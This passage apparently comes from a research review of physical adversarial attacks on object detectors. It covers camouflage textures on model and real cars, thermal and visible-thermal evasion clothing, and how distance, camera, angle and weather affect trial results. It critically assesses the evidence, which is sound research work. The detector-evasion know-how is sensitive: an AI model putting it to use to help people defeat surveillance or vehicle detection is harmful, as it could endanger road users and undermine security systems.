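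The order of the patterns hardly changed, but ACTIVE's AP nearly doubled. Fog doesn't explain the increase, because ACTIVE's AP in the first trial was also low at noon, in the afternoon and at night. The camera angles and locations differed, and the prints may have too. A ranking from one such trial is therefore more reliable than its AP figures.

Performance doesn't drop by a fixed amount from simulation to scale models either. In the first paper, every pattern except DAS worked better on the models than in the simulation, and the team suspects that its camera positions made the attack easier. In the extended paper, the patterns worked much worse on the models.

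### The 1:20 model on a turntable

Liu and colleagues 3D-printed a model of a 1996 Chevrolet Impala, stuck printed textures on parts of it and filmed it on a turntable with a fixed camera, from level and from 20 degrees above. They don't give the camera distance, lighting or background in their description of the set-up. Of the four model trials, only theirs used a random pattern as a control. They also tested the second renderer and the adjusted flat map separately. The table shows the percentage of frames in which each detector found the car.

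| Texture | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.8% | 62.5% | 84.1% |
| Random | 81.8% | 44.3% | 95.5% |
| FCA | 68.2% | 28.4% | 87.5% |
| CAC | 61.4% | 4.5% | 85.2% |
| Two renderers, full method | 9.1% | 1.1% | 70.5% |
| Without the second renderer | 50.0% | 78.4% | 77.3% |
| Without the adjusted map | 45.5% | 79.5% | 81.8% |

The evidence is good for Faster R-CNN, the detector the team had optimised the texture for. A random pattern had no effect, the full method hid the car in nine in ten frames, and leaving out either step removed about half of the benefit. The YOLOv3 results are harder to interpret, because that detector missed the original model car in more than a third of frames and found the car more often with the textures made without one of the steps than it found the original. The effect on SSD was small, although the same texture had an attack success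 rate of 87.2% on that detector in the simulation.

The table takes about 28 seconds to turn once, or 840 frames of video. But every percentage in the physical results is a multiple of 1/88, which suggests that the team scored only 88 frames per texture. If so, the 9.1% represents eight frames and the 1.1% represents one.

Poor results for the older methods may partly reflect how their textures were printed. The textures had no usable flat layout, so Liu and colleagues printed rendered pictures of the car and cut out the patterned parts. Even so, one older method, FCA, hid the car better than the new method on DINO, a transformer-based detector (5.7% against 12.5%), although Liu and colleagues claim the lowest figures throughout for the new method.

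### What a model keeps and what it loses

A good scale model has the right shape, and a camera can view it from the same directions as a real car. It can also have the right apparent size:

equivalent distance = distance to the model × scale

A 1:24 model filmed from 0.5 m looks as large in the picture as a real car filmed from 12 m. If the pattern is also to scale, each patch of colour covers the same number of pixels as on the real car. Tests on a scale model can therefore show whether a texture still works after printing, on a curved body and from many angles.

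Zhou and colleagues give camera distances of 5, 10 and 15 cm for the 1:12 trials, which by the same formula are equivalent to 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8 m from a real car. Their simulations used distances of about 5 to 20 m. The model is roughly 40 cm long, and a phone 5 cm away could hardly fit all of it into the picture, so the stated distances may be wrong. If they are right, the trials tested only extreme close-ups.

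Several things do not shrink with the car:

- Paper and stickers reflect light differently from car paint, which can mirror the sky and the street. The sticker-like surface in the extended RAUCA simulation suited the models but not a painted car. Road dirt would change the colours further.
- Haze depends on the real distance. Suppose fog halves the contrast over 12 m. Over the 0.5 m to a 1:24 model, the contrast falls by only about 3%. A smoke machine can make up for this with thicker fog, but only if the density is right and stays constant.
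- At very short range, a lens may focus on the near headlight and blur the rear of the model, whereas a real car at the equivalent distance would be sharp from end to end.
- A real car moving at 10 m/s travels 10 cm during an exposure of a hundredth of a second, which can blur the pattern. The photographed models stood still, and the turntable moved slowly.
- Asphalt looks coarse beside a small car, and a desktop has no traffic. Detectors learn from whole photographs, so an odd background can lower the score of an ordinary model too.

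If a detector often misses the unpainted model, as YOLOv3 did on the turntable, it isn't responding to the model as it would to a real car. A low score for the camouflaged model is then weaker evidence that the camouflage works.

### Real cars under printed patterns

Du and colleagues avoided the scale problem by testing on real cars. They noted that earlier physical work on cars had used simulators or, at most, toy cars, and that earlier aerial studies had never printed their patterns. They trained YOLOv3 further on about 20,000 overhead pictures of cars, then optimised patterns against it with full access to the model.

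The team filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 m up, and a car park with about 400 spaces from a drone at 60 m. They optimised a separate pattern for each site, using several hundred photographs of that site. This gave the attack an advantage, because each pattern only had to work at the site it was optimised for.

The roof pattern was a sheet about 1.2 m by 0.8 m. The ground pattern was three strips, each 3.2 m long and 20 cm wide, around three sides of the car. The team tried the strips only in the side street because the cars in the car park stood too close together. The loss had the same three parts as the loss for the 2019 cardboard patch.

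They printed the patterns on coated paper and filmed a grey, a white and a blue car with and without them. Their main measure was

score ratio = average objectness with the pattern / average objectness without it

A lower ratio means a stronger attack. If a car normally scores 0.9, its average score under attack would be 0.31 at a ratio of 0.343 and 0.67 at a ratio of 0.746. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would probably miss the car in most frames at the lower ratio and find it in most frames at the higher one, though an average doesn't show how the scores vary between frames.

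| Car and site | Roof, sun, still | Roof, shade, still | Roof, sun and shade, moving | Ground, sun, still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, side street | 0.251 | 0.255 | 0.343 | 0.429 |
| White, side street | 0.285 | 0.197 | 0.286 | 0.748 |
| Grey, car park | 0.509 | – | – | – |
| White, car park | 0.746 | – | – | – |
| Blue, car park | – | 0.208 | – | – |

The scores fell in every condition, by between 25% and 80%, though the paper's text gives the upper figure as 85%. In the side street, the roof pattern also worked on moving cars, which no scale-model trial had tested.

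The roof pattern was much weaker in the car park, at least in sunlight, although the pattern for that site had been the stronger of the two roof patterns in the digital test. For the white car, the ratio was 0.285 at one site and 0.746 at the other. The ground pattern also did better than the roof pattern digitally but worse in the physical test. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, suggest that the roof pattern worked better physically because it stayed visible. From a tenth floor, the car can hide part of a ground strip on its far side.

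The biggest gap in the trial is that nobody filmed a car with a random pattern. In the digital test, random patterns on the roof lowered the scores by 29% in the side street and 51% in the car park. The optimised pattern lowered the real white car's score in the car park by only 25%, so an ordinary coloured sheet might have done as much. In the side street, the roof pattern lowered scores by 66% to 80%, so covering the roof is less likely to explain the whole effect there.

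### Light and weather

The physical trial compared only sun and shade. In the side street, the grey car's score ratio was almost the same in both, while the white car's was lower in shade. In the car park, the team filmed the blue car only in shade and the other two only in sun, so the difference between 0.208 and 0.746 could come from the light, the car or both. The blue car also had a lower score than the others before it carried a pattern. Du and colleagues say that cost, flight permission and staffing kept them from filming every combination.

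They studied rain, snow, fog and autumn leaves only by adding them to photographs with software. The table shows the average reduction in score.

| Pattern | Side street, as photographed | Side street, weather added | Car park, as photographed | Car park, weather added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof, optimised without weather | 71.2% | 61.5% | 87.8% | 76.8% |
| Roof, optimised with weather | 60.2% | 55.8% | 85.6% | 69.3% |
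| Roof, random | 29.0% | 30.3% | 51.3% | 29.4% |
| Ground, optimised without weather | 81.4% | 70.6% | – | – |
| Ground, random | 22.0% | 29.1% | – | – |

The optimised patterns were less effective in simulated weather but kept much of their effect. Adding simulated weather to the optimisation made the patterns less effective, even on pictures with weather, and the team had no explanation for this. RAUCA had benefited from optimising under varied weather, but only with a renderer that showed the weather properly on the car.

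Woo and Lee repeated the digital test for the side street and also concluded that adding weather didn't help, but that conclusion depends on the measure. In all six comparisons, the patterns optimised with weather reduced the score less than those optimised without it, but lowered mean AP more. For the roof pattern on unaltered pictures, mean AP was 4.1% with weather in the optimisation and 6.0% without. A random roof pattern lowered mean AP from 56.2% to 20.0%, which makes the lack of a printed random pattern in the real trial more serious. Simulated weather alone lowered mean AP to 34.2%, so some cars would be missed on a foggy day even without camouflage.

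### Later aerial work

Woo and Lee's paper also contains a table of physical results, which they credit to an earlier work. All 11 score ratios and the total numbers of frames match those of Du and colleagues, so the table is not independent confirmation.

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) got a very different result. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, they placed printed patches in desert scenes and found them "entirely ineffective" against detectors trained on overhead images. They concluded that the real-world threat from adversarial examples may be overstated. Scores did fall in the side street, but this result is a reason not to treat success at one site as typical. *CBA* (2023), which moved the attack to the background around the target, still described physical attacks on aerial detection as "somewhat scarce".

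The trial by Du and colleagues provides no direct evidence about satellite imagery, although they also presented their findings as a threat to it. Their cameras were 40 to 60 m away, while a satellite photographs a car through the whole atmosphere and with far fewer pixels.

### What follows for a full-size car

None of these trials filmed a real car fully covered in a texture. In the scale-model trials, a printed texture could hide a small car from particular detectors from many directions. In the aerial trial, a paper pattern on a real car's roof coincided with a large drop in the score of a detector that the designers knew completely. Neither result gives a success rate for a painted car on a road, and they can't be combined to give one because the patterns, camera positions and detectors were all different.

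A failure on a scale model may be more informative than a success. DAS had almost no effect on the 1:12 models, where the camera was close, the car stood still and no traffic got in the way, so the same texture probably wouldn't work much better on a busy road. A texture that succeeds on a model could still fail on a real car because of the paint, distance or movement.

In the most useful next trial, researchers would put the same texture on a scale model and a real car and film both from equivalent distances, along with plain and randomly coloured versions of each. If the scale-model and real-car results agreed across several textures and detectors, researchers could rely on the cheaper scale models with more confidence.

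## Clothing tested on thermal cameras and on paired visible and thermal cameras

The patterns described so far work through colour, which a thermal camera does not record. It forms its image from the infrared radiation that objects give off, so it also works in the dark. The image has a single grey channel, in which warmer surfaces usually look brighter. The heat a surface gives off follows the Stefan–Boltzmann law:

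M = εσT⁴

M is the power radiated per unit of area, σ is a constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. The emissivity, ε, measures how well a material radiates, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is high for skin and cloth and low for polished metal.

Ink changes which visible light the cloth reflects but has little effect on its temperature or emissivity. A shirt with a bold print therefore looks almost plain in a thermal image, so the detector has no pattern to respond to.

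To draw a pattern in the thermal image, designers have to change the surface's temperature or its emissivity. If the outside of a shirt is at 30 °C, an insulated patch at 22 °C radiates about 10% less than the rest of the shirt. A metal film with an emissivity of 0.06 can be as warm as the shirt and still look cold, because it mostly reflects the heat of its surroundings. In a room at 20 °C, the film would appear to be at about 21 °C.

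### From warm spots to insulated clothes

In *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021) used a hand-held board of small bulbs in what they describe as the first physical attack on a thermal person detector. They first optimised an unconstrained grey pattern against YOLOv3, but could not build its fine speckle. They then modelled each bulb as a bright spot that fades smoothly outwards and optimised only the positions of 22 spots. In filmed tests the board lowered AP by 34.48%, while a blank board of the same size lowered it by 14.91%, so covering part of the body may explain over two fifths of the effect. The board worked only from about one direction, usually the front.

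Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, moved to a whole garment. They divided the cloth into squares and used optimisation to choose which ones to insulate. Insulated squares stay cooler on the outside and look dark on a thermal camera, so the pattern resembles a QR code. The team repeated a block of 20 × 20 squares and optimised random crops of the repeated pattern, much as AdvTexture does with colour. Their loss also penalised the number of insulated squares, to save material and keep the garment breathable.

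Five volunteers turned on the spot 3, 5 and 7 m from a thermal camera, which gave 900 frames per garment. The table shows how much each garment lowered YOLOv3's AP.

| Clothing | Digital test | Filmed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 4.0% |
| Fully insulated | 30.1% | 22.8% |
| Random squares | 57.9% | 28.3% |
| Optimised squares | 87.7% | 64.6% |

The fully insulated garment covered more of the body with insulation than the patterned one but had about a third of the effect, so the pattern does more than hold back the wearer's heat. Presumably the detector still recognises a dark torso with a warm head as a person. The optimised garment worked best from the front and back, and its success rate fell faster beyond 7 m.

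### Insulating squares placed on a 3D model

The same group's *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, posted in August 2026, describes a coat that looks ordinary to the eye but has 36 small insulating squares on the inside. The group used a 3D model of a clothed person to optimise each square's position and rotation.

The team photographed real clothes with a thermal camera, by day and night, indoors and outdoors, and wrapped the photographs around the model, because turning a colour model grey would not give it realistic temperatures. During optimisation, the software switched between these versions and varied the darkness of the squares to imitate changes in air temperature. The loss combined the highest detection score on the wearer with a term that spread the squares apart.

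In the digital test on YOLOv9, the ASR rose from 22.38% with 6 squares to 86.38% with 36, but fell to 83.73% with 60.

In the physical trial, eight volunteers turned on the spot at 3, 5 and 7 m. The team extracted 6,000 images from 100 videos, with a third of the images for each kind of clothing. They used a confidence threshold of 0.7.

| Clothing | ASR, digital | ASR, filmed indoors | ASR, filmed outdoors |
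|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.65% | 7.12% | 8.38% |
| 36 squares placed at random | 38.19% | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| 36 squares, optimised | 86.38% | 80.11% | 76.85% |

The random coat had just as many squares, so the arrangement of the squares accounts for the difference of about 54 points in both settings. This is strong evidence that the method works, but only against the detector it was optimised for and at fairly short range. When the wearer faced the camera, the attack success rate stayed above 78% from 3 to 8 m and then dropped quickly.

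The ASR also varied with posture. It was 81.06% for people standing with their arms at their sides, like the 3D model. Crossed arms, which cover squares on the chest, reduced it to 60.79%, or 56.19% if the person was also sitting.

### How a detector combines two images

A paired system films the same scene with a visible and a thermal camera. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, a paper from the CVPR 2026 computer vision conference, tested clothing on four arrangements:

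- Early fusion joins the images before detection, for example into one image with three colour channels and one thermal channel.
- Mid-fusion processes each image separately at first, then joins the features that the network has extracted from them.
- Late fusion produces boxes and scores from each image and then merges them.
- Independent detectors each analyse one image and report their own results.

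The rule for merging visible and thermal results affects how much an attack on one image can achieve. If a printed shirt lowers the visible score to 0.3 while the thermal score stays at 0.8, a late-fusion system that averages the scores gets 0.55 and misses the wearer at a threshold of 0.6. A system that keeps the higher score gets 0.8 and still detects the wearer. An attack meant to work on paired cameras therefore needs a pattern in both images.

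### Why the colour and thermal areas do not overlap

An earlier design, MAP (2022), placed a colour patch and a thermal patch side by side, which doubled the size. In *Multispectral Invisible Coating* (2023), Kim, Yu and Ro instead made a suit, known as MIC, by laying transparent, low-emissivity films over a printed pattern. The print supplied the colours, and the films produced a second pattern in the thermal image.

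The drawback is that the films let through only about 70% of visible light. Light crosses the film twice, on its way to the print and back, so roughly half returns (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The films also add a metallic tint. Kim and colleagues allowed for the change in colour during optimisation, but the print still loses contrast.

Zhu and colleagues avoided this by giving each cell of the cloth one job. A cell is either printed fabric, with any colour and the wearer's warmth, or metal film, with a fixed colour and a cold appearance:

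cell = p × (chosen colour, body heat) + (1 − p) × (film colour, film heat)

Here p is 1 for fabric and 0 for film. The print keeps its full brightness, but cells used for the thermal pattern can't be used for the colour pattern, so the software has to optimise the two patterns together.

Each cell must be all fabric or all film, an all-or-nothing choice like the choice of a tile in AdvTiles. If p drifts to 0.6 during optimisation, the software is choosing colours for a cell that is 60% fabric and 40% film, which nobody can make. Rounding p only at the end would spoil those colours. At each step, the team therefore rounded p in a new random selection of about 70% of the cells and adjusted only their colours. In the other cells, it adjusted only p. In the digital test, this raised the ASR from 78.6% to 100% on the early-fusion detector and from 46.4% to 99.4% on the thermal version of YOLOv11.

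### The trial with paired cameras

Five volunteers took part in groups of two to four. They wore the adversarial clothes, ordinary clothes, or clothes with colours and film arranged at random, or they held UAP, an earlier patch for both kinds of camera. The team filmed them from all sides, from 2 to 15 m away, indoors and outdoors, between morning and nightfall, and took 5,220 pairs of images from the 116 videos. A person counted as undetected if no box had both a confidence of at least 0.6 and an IoU of at least 0.5.

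| Filmed ASR | Early fusion | Mid-fusion | Late fusion | YOLOv11, visible | YOLOv11, thermal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes | 15.2% | 19.6% | 15.3% | 9.4% | 11.6% |
| Random pattern | 15.6% | 21.5% | 15.3% | 8.8% | 9.7% |
| UAP patch | 33.4% | 33.3% | 27.6% | 21.0% | 22.2% |
| Adversarial clothes | 73.5% | 76.5% | 79.2% | 61.2% | 64.4% |

The adversarial clothes averaged 71.0%, compared with 99.6% in the digital test. The random pattern did no better than ordinary clothes, so the optimised arrangement probably caused most of the misses. Subtracting the rate for ordinary clothes leaves an effect of 52 to 64 percentage points. These white-box results are averages over distances, angles and scenes, so they don't show how well the clothes worked at 15 m or after dark.

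For YOLOv11, the table gives the two rates separately. It does not show how often both detectors missed the wearer in the same pair of images, which an operator who raises an alarm when either detector finds someone needs to know. If the misses were independent, the joint rate would be 0.612 × 0.644, or about 39%. Depending on how often they coincided, it could be anything from 25.6% to 61.2%.

The comparison with UAP favours the clothes because UAP is a flat patch, which loses its effect when the holder turns away. MAP and MIC would also have been useful comparisons, but the team lacked the special materials needed to include them in the filmed trial. MIC matters more because it is also a full suit, and the new clothes were meant to improve on its overlapping design. Without it, the trial shows that the non-overlapping pattern works, but not that it works better than an overlapping one.

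The digital test did include MIC, which reached 24.0% on the mid-fusion detector, compared with 100% for the new pattern. But Kim and colleagues had designed MIC for a different detector. Zhu and colleagues followed the published method and code but do not say whether they re-optimised it for the detectors in their test. The gap could therefore be due to poor transfer between detectors as well as the dimmer print.

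### A shirt that shows its pattern when heated

Long, Jiang and colleagues hid a colour pattern under a dark dye that turns clear when warm (*Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, 2025, also presented at CVPR 2026). Until it is heated, the garment looks like a black T-shirt. Heating elements inside it reveal the pattern within 50 seconds and form warm shapes in the thermal image.

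The abstract gives a physical success rate above 80%, but the paper supports this only with example pictures from rooms, a lift, a shopping mall and a street. It has no table of filmed results and no count of wearers or frames. In digital tests, the ASR ranged from 38.4% on DETR to 54.4% on YOLOv3 for visible images from the Inria collection, and from 80.2% to 88.6% for thermal images from another collection. The 80% may therefore describe only the thermal side, or selected scenes. The team reports that the shirt works only within a viewing angle of 35 degrees, so it lacks the all-round effect of the full-coverage clothes.

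### Air temperature, sun, wind and time worn

A printed colour stays much the same in any weather, but a thermal pattern depends on temperature differences that the weather can remove. A simple model of an insulated garment shows why:

surface temperature = air temperature + k × (skin temperature − air temperature)

The factor k is smaller where the garment is insulated. Suppose it is 0.6 for plain cloth and 0.3 for an insulated square, and the skin is at 33 °C. In air at 10 °C, the cloth is at 23.8 °C and the square at 16.9 °C, a difference of 6.9 degrees. In air at 30 °C, the difference is 0.9 degrees, so the pattern nearly disappears.

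Wind also tends to weaken the pattern, because it brings both surfaces closer to air temperature. Sunlight heats the garment from outside and could make the insulated squares warmer than the cloth around them. The appearance of metal film depends more on what it reflects, so the film may look different under a clear sky than beside a sunlit wall.

The table shows which of these conditions each paper's main text reports on separately.

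| Clothing | Air temperature | Sun | Wind | Time worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulated pattern, 2022 | No | No | No | No |
| Insulating squares, August 2026 | Mentioned, not measured | Sunny, cloudy and foggy | No | Up to 5 hours |
| Print and metal film, 2026 | No | No, all times of day averaged | No | No |
| Heated T-shirt, 2025 | No | No | No | No |

Only the August 2026 study tested its clothing in different kinds of weather. The attack success rate was 78.08% in sunny weather, 75.83% in cloudy weather and 74.58% in fog, with 1,200 images for each. These differences are small, but the paper gives no air temperatures, and a cold sunny day would preserve the pattern much better than a hot one. It also doesn't report how often the detector missed people in ordinary clothes in each kind of weather, so it could have missed some of the people in fog whatever they wore.

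The attack success rate fell steadily from 83.17% at the start to 77.83% after five hours of wear. The insulation may have warmed gradually, although the team did not measure its temperature. The drop of about five points suggests that the coat keeps working for hours, at least in that day's conditions.

Hot weather is probably the most serious limit. The team says that above about 30 °C the squares come close to body temperature, so the pattern no longer shows clearly. They offer this as a possible reason for the lower outdoor rate but report no trial at that temperature. Hot weather could also affect the heated T-shirt. Its dye turns clear between 28 and 32 °C, so the print might appear before the wearer switches on the heat, and the warm shapes would stand out less from the body.

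## Setting up an outdoor trial: distance, camera, light and movement

Patterns printed in colour can also do worse outdoors than indoors. Xu and colleagues filmed their T-shirts indoors, on a street, and in new places with new people. The table shows the ASR in each setting.

| Shirt and detector | Indoors | Outdoors | New scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial T-shirt, YOLOv2 | 64% | 47% | 59% |
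| Adversarial T-shirt, Faster R-CNN | 50% | 42% | 48% |
| 2019 patch on a T-shirt, YOLOv2 | 19% | 17% | 17% |

The team attributes the lower outdoor rate to changing light, but that rate comes from only six videos (288 frames) of a single street. The street was also not in the training videos, whereas the lift and hallway used in the indoor test were. In extra tests on YOLOv2, the rate was 73% in a busy office, 65% in a car park and 54% at a crossroads with traffic and crowds. These places differ in light, distance and background, so finding out which condition mattered would require a trial that changes one at a time.

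### How many pixels the detector receives

A detector works with pixels, so a distance in metres means little without the lens angle and the image size. For a lens without distortion, the width of a shirt in the image is

pixels = image width × shirt width / (2 × distance × tan(half the lens angle))

With a 60-degree lens, the camera covers a strip 4.62 m wide at a distance of 4 m. If the software reduces the image to 416 pixels across, each metre spans 90 pixels, and a shirt 45 cm wide spans about 41.

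*AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested clothing with a real surveillance camera, which has a lens angle of 87.6 degrees and produces images 1,920 pixels wide. The table compares it with the 60-degree lens. The last column assumes that the software reduces the camera's images to 416 pixels, the size the team used during optimisation.

| Distance | Shirt width, 60-degree lens, 416-pixel image | Surveillance camera, full image | Surveillance camera, 416-pixel image |
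|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 41 pixels | 113 pixels | 24 pixels |
| 10 m | 16 pixels | 45 pixels | 10 pixels |
| 20 m | 8 pixels | 23 pixels | 5 pixels |
| 30 m | 5 pixels | 15 pixels | 3 pixels |

At 20 m, the 60-degree lens leaves one pixel for every 5.6 cm of cloth, so any smaller detail merges with whatever is around it. Shrinking the surveillance camera's image removes more than three quarters of the pixels across the shirt. Two trials at the same distance can therefore give the detector very different pictures of the same pattern.

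Xu and colleagues' videos were also 416 pixels wide. Their T-shirt worked well up to 4 m, but beyond 7 m the camera no longer captured the pattern clearly. With the 60-degree lens, a shirt at 7 m would be 23 pixels wide. AdvTexture also lost most of its effect by 7 m.

Terms such as "moderate distance" are too vague to replace a measurement. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes a trial with 20 runs for each combination of distance and angle, and uses "moderate" to mean 1 to 1.5 m. At 1.5 m, the shirt in the example would be 108 pixels wide. Success at that range is little evidence of how a patch would perform against a camera across a street.

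Detectors also miss more people in ordinary clothes as distance increases. A digital test in *AdvTiles* shows how much this can inflate a success rate:

| Pattern | ASR at 3 m | 4.5 m | 6 m | 7.5 m | 9 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTiles | 95.9% | 94.4% | 93.0% | 71.8% | 60.8% |
| AdvCaT | 65.2% | 40.8% | 42.0% | 33.5% | 29.1% |
| Random camouflage | 16.8% | 24.0% | 30.1% | 30.1% | 32.2% |

AdvTiles was 79 points ahead of random camouflage at 3 m but only 29 points ahead at 9 m, where AdvCaT fell slightly behind random camouflage. A trial therefore needs a control garment at every distance.

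### Making a pattern work both near and far

In *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) investigated why patterns fail at long range. Earlier methods imitated distance by shrinking the pattern, but a distant object also looks hazier and more blurred. The team built a converter that adds these effects during optimisation.

The converter first mixes the colour of the object with the colour of the sky:

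colour seen = c × e^(−βd) + s × (1 − e^(−βd))

Here c is the object's colour, s is the sky's colour, d is the distance and β depends on how clear the air is. Suppose β is 0.005 per metre and the sky has a grey value of 0.8. At 40 m, a dark patch with a value of 0.2 then appears as 0.31, while a light patch with a value of 0.8 stays the same. The contrast between them falls from 0.6 to 0.49.

The next step blurs the picture the way a camera's filter and sensor do. At longer range, the image of the person shrinks but the blur stays the same size on the sensor, so the blur covers more of the pattern. Finally, eight filters imitate the sharpening, contrast and colour changes that a phone applies to its photographs.

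The team printed 45 images and photographed them at seven distances on five days to set the converter's 15 adjustable values. In a test on nine other images, the converter's error stayed at about 0.11 at every distance, while the error from plain shrinking rose from 0.11 to 0.16.

More realistic images exposed a second problem, because the shapes that work best at long range differ from those that work best close up. A distant camera captures only the large shapes of a pattern, while a nearby one also captures its fine texture. The team therefore optimised the pattern mainly on distant images first, then mainly on close ones, with a penalty for changing the large shapes. It also used smaller pieces of the pattern for the close images, so the distant images determined the overall design.

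In the main physical test, people held a 72 × 50 cm printed sheet at seven distances from 3.5 to 41 m. The team tested each pattern in three trials, each with a different person and place, and took about 30 images per distance in each trial. Against YOLOv5, the average ASR was 22% with neither improvement, 65% with the converter and 74% with both. When the team instead made the usual random changes in colour and noise three or ten times larger, the average fell from 22% to 10% and 8% respectively.

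They then tested the sheet at eight other distances:

| ASR at | 5 m | 9 m | 15 m | 21 m | 28 m | 38 m | 45 m | 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised sheet | 39% | 41% | 98% | 93% | 97% | 73% | 65% | 100% |
| Random sheet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 1% | 20% | 100% |
| No sheet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 29% | 98% |

Cheng and colleagues report an average of 76% for the optimised sheet. This includes 50 m, where YOLOv5 missed nearly everyone even without the sheet. Excluding that distance only lowers the average to 72%, but a trial should stop where the detector loses people in ordinary clothes. The sheet also worked much better from 15 to 28 m than at 5 or 9 m, so a pattern doesn't always weaken steadily with distance. A trial filmed only at close range would have underrated this sheet.

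The team also made shirts and trousers and tested them over the original seven distances. The average ASR on YOLOv5 was 76% from the front and back and 61% from the side. An older pattern, which used AdvTexture's toroidal cropping without its generator, averaged 37% from the front and back. Random and ordinary clothes had almost no effect from any direction. These are strong results for such a long range, but the 76% depends on an IoU requirement of 0.5. At 0.1 it falls to 39%, because YOLOv5 drew small person boxes around human-like shapes in the pattern. The average for clothes made for Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, fell only from 71% at 0.5 to 68% at 0.1.

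### Changing the camera

Each camera has its own lens, sensor and image processing, so a pattern could work on one and fail on another. Cheng and colleagues tested their sheet with three phones. The average ASR was 74% with the Xiaomi phone they had used throughout, 72% with an Oppo and 68% with a Huawei. The pattern didn't depend on one phone, but three phones are a narrow sample, and a street camera may have a wider lens, heavier video compression and a dirty cover.

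*AdvTiles* cites a paper devoted to this problem, *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2024). A camera-agnostic attack is meant to work whichever camera takes the picture.

To isolate the camera's effect, researchers can film the same walk with several cameras mounted side by side. If they film on separate occasions, a six-point difference, like the one between the Xiaomi and the Huawei, could also come from the light or the wearer's movements.

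### Viewing angle and camera height

The success rate of Xu and colleagues' T-shirt dropped sharply when the wearer stood at 30 degrees to the camera. A flat pattern still looks 87% as wide from that angle, so narrowing alone can't explain the drop. The team attributes it to part of the pattern going out of sight, as it would on a curved chest.

Raising the camera hides other parts of the clothes. In a digital test, *AdvTiles* raised the camera from 5 to 30 degrees above the horizontal. The ASR fell from 98.8% to 88.9% for AdvTiles and from 47.0% to 15.1% for AdvCaT. Random camouflage had an ASR of 16.4% at 30 degrees, so AdvCaT no longer had an advantage over it.

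Huang and colleagues designed their clothing for cameras above head height. They optimised the pattern on photographs of people and on a rendered 3D person seen from many angles, with roadside camera images as backgrounds. In the physical trial, they mounted the surveillance camera 3 m high indoors and 5 m high outdoors. From a height of 5 m, the downward angle to a person 5 m away is 45 degrees at the feet and about 37 degrees at the chest. At 30 m, the angles are 9.5 and about 7 degrees.

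The team also filmed the wearer from all directions. On YOLOv5, the clothes had an ASR above 80% from the front and sides but a lower one from some angles behind. On YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, the ASR was high from most directions but close to zero from a few at the rear. An average over all directions would hide these weaker angles.

The reported set-up for this part of the trial is inconsistent. The paper gives a camera height of 5 m and a distance of 3 m, but a camera at that height is more than 3 m from the head of anyone under 2 m tall. If the 3 m is the distance along the ground, the camera pointed down at about 59 degrees, outside the range of 9.5 to 45 degrees that the team gives for its outdoor trial. Trials with raised cameras should report both the height and the distance along the ground so that readers can calculate the angle.

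In simulation, the pattern's ASR was close to 100% with the camera angled down by up to 60 degrees, and fell to 57.3% between 80 and 90 degrees, where the head and shoulders hide much of the torso. Huang and colleagues conclude that cameras angled down by more than 45 degrees have some natural resistance to such patterns, but their simulation supports this only above 60 degrees.

### Light and weather

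To test distance, Huang and colleagues filmed a person walking from 5 to 30 m in good and in poor light, and ran five detectors on the videos. In good light, the clothes kept YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 scores mostly below the 0.5 threshold, and YOLOv5 detected the wearer only occasionally. Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR were more reliable at close range but did worse further away.

In poor light, the detectors' reliable range fell by 2 to 5 m even when people wore ordinary clothes. The adversarial clothes shortened it further. The team plotted the individual detections but gave no success rate for each distance, so it is unclear how large the effect was at, for example, 20 m. The team claims that the attack works at up to 40 m, although the filmed test stopped at 30 m.

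Huang and colleagues tested the effect of weather only in computer-generated images, viewed from 8 to 12 m away at a downward angle of 60 degrees. The table gives the share of people missed with no pattern and with the pattern made for YOLOv5.

| Weather | No pattern | With pattern | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 5.6% | 34.6% | 29 points |
| Clear night | 30.6% | 66.7% | 36 points |
| Heavy rain | 6.9% | 27.8% | 21 points |
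| Fog | 26.4% | 69.4% | 43 points |
| Fog and rain | 13.9% | 68.1% | 54 points |

The high rates at night and in fog are partly due to the conditions, because the detector also missed people who weren't wearing the pattern. Even after subtracting those misses, the pattern had a larger effect at night and in fog than in sunshine. Heavy rain made it less effective. The simulated weather produced at least one odd result: the detector missed fewer people without the pattern in fog with rain than in fog alone. Only filming in real weather could show whether wet cloth, drops on the lens and street lighting have the same effects as the simulation.

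A rating such as "poor light" is also hard to reproduce. A light meter reading and the camera's exposure time would let another team recreate the conditions. It would also help to record whether the camera had switched to infrared, because many surveillance cameras do this after dark, and printed colours look different in the resulting black-and-white image.

### Posture and movement

Xu and colleagues filmed people in three postures, facing the camera from 1 to 2 m away. Against YOLOv2, the T-shirt had an ASR of 63% when the wearer ran on the spot, 53% when they crouched and 32% when they sat. Sitting hides more of the shirt, so in this test covering the pattern weakened the attack more than moving it did.

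Huang and colleagues compared six postures in ten videos, five indoors and five outdoors. They made their pattern for the smallest version of YOLOv5. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector found the wearer, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Clothing | Standing | Turning | Swinging arms | Walking | Running | Sneaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
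| AdvTexture | 8.4% | 21.7% | 61.3% | 53.3% | 48.9% | 16.8% |
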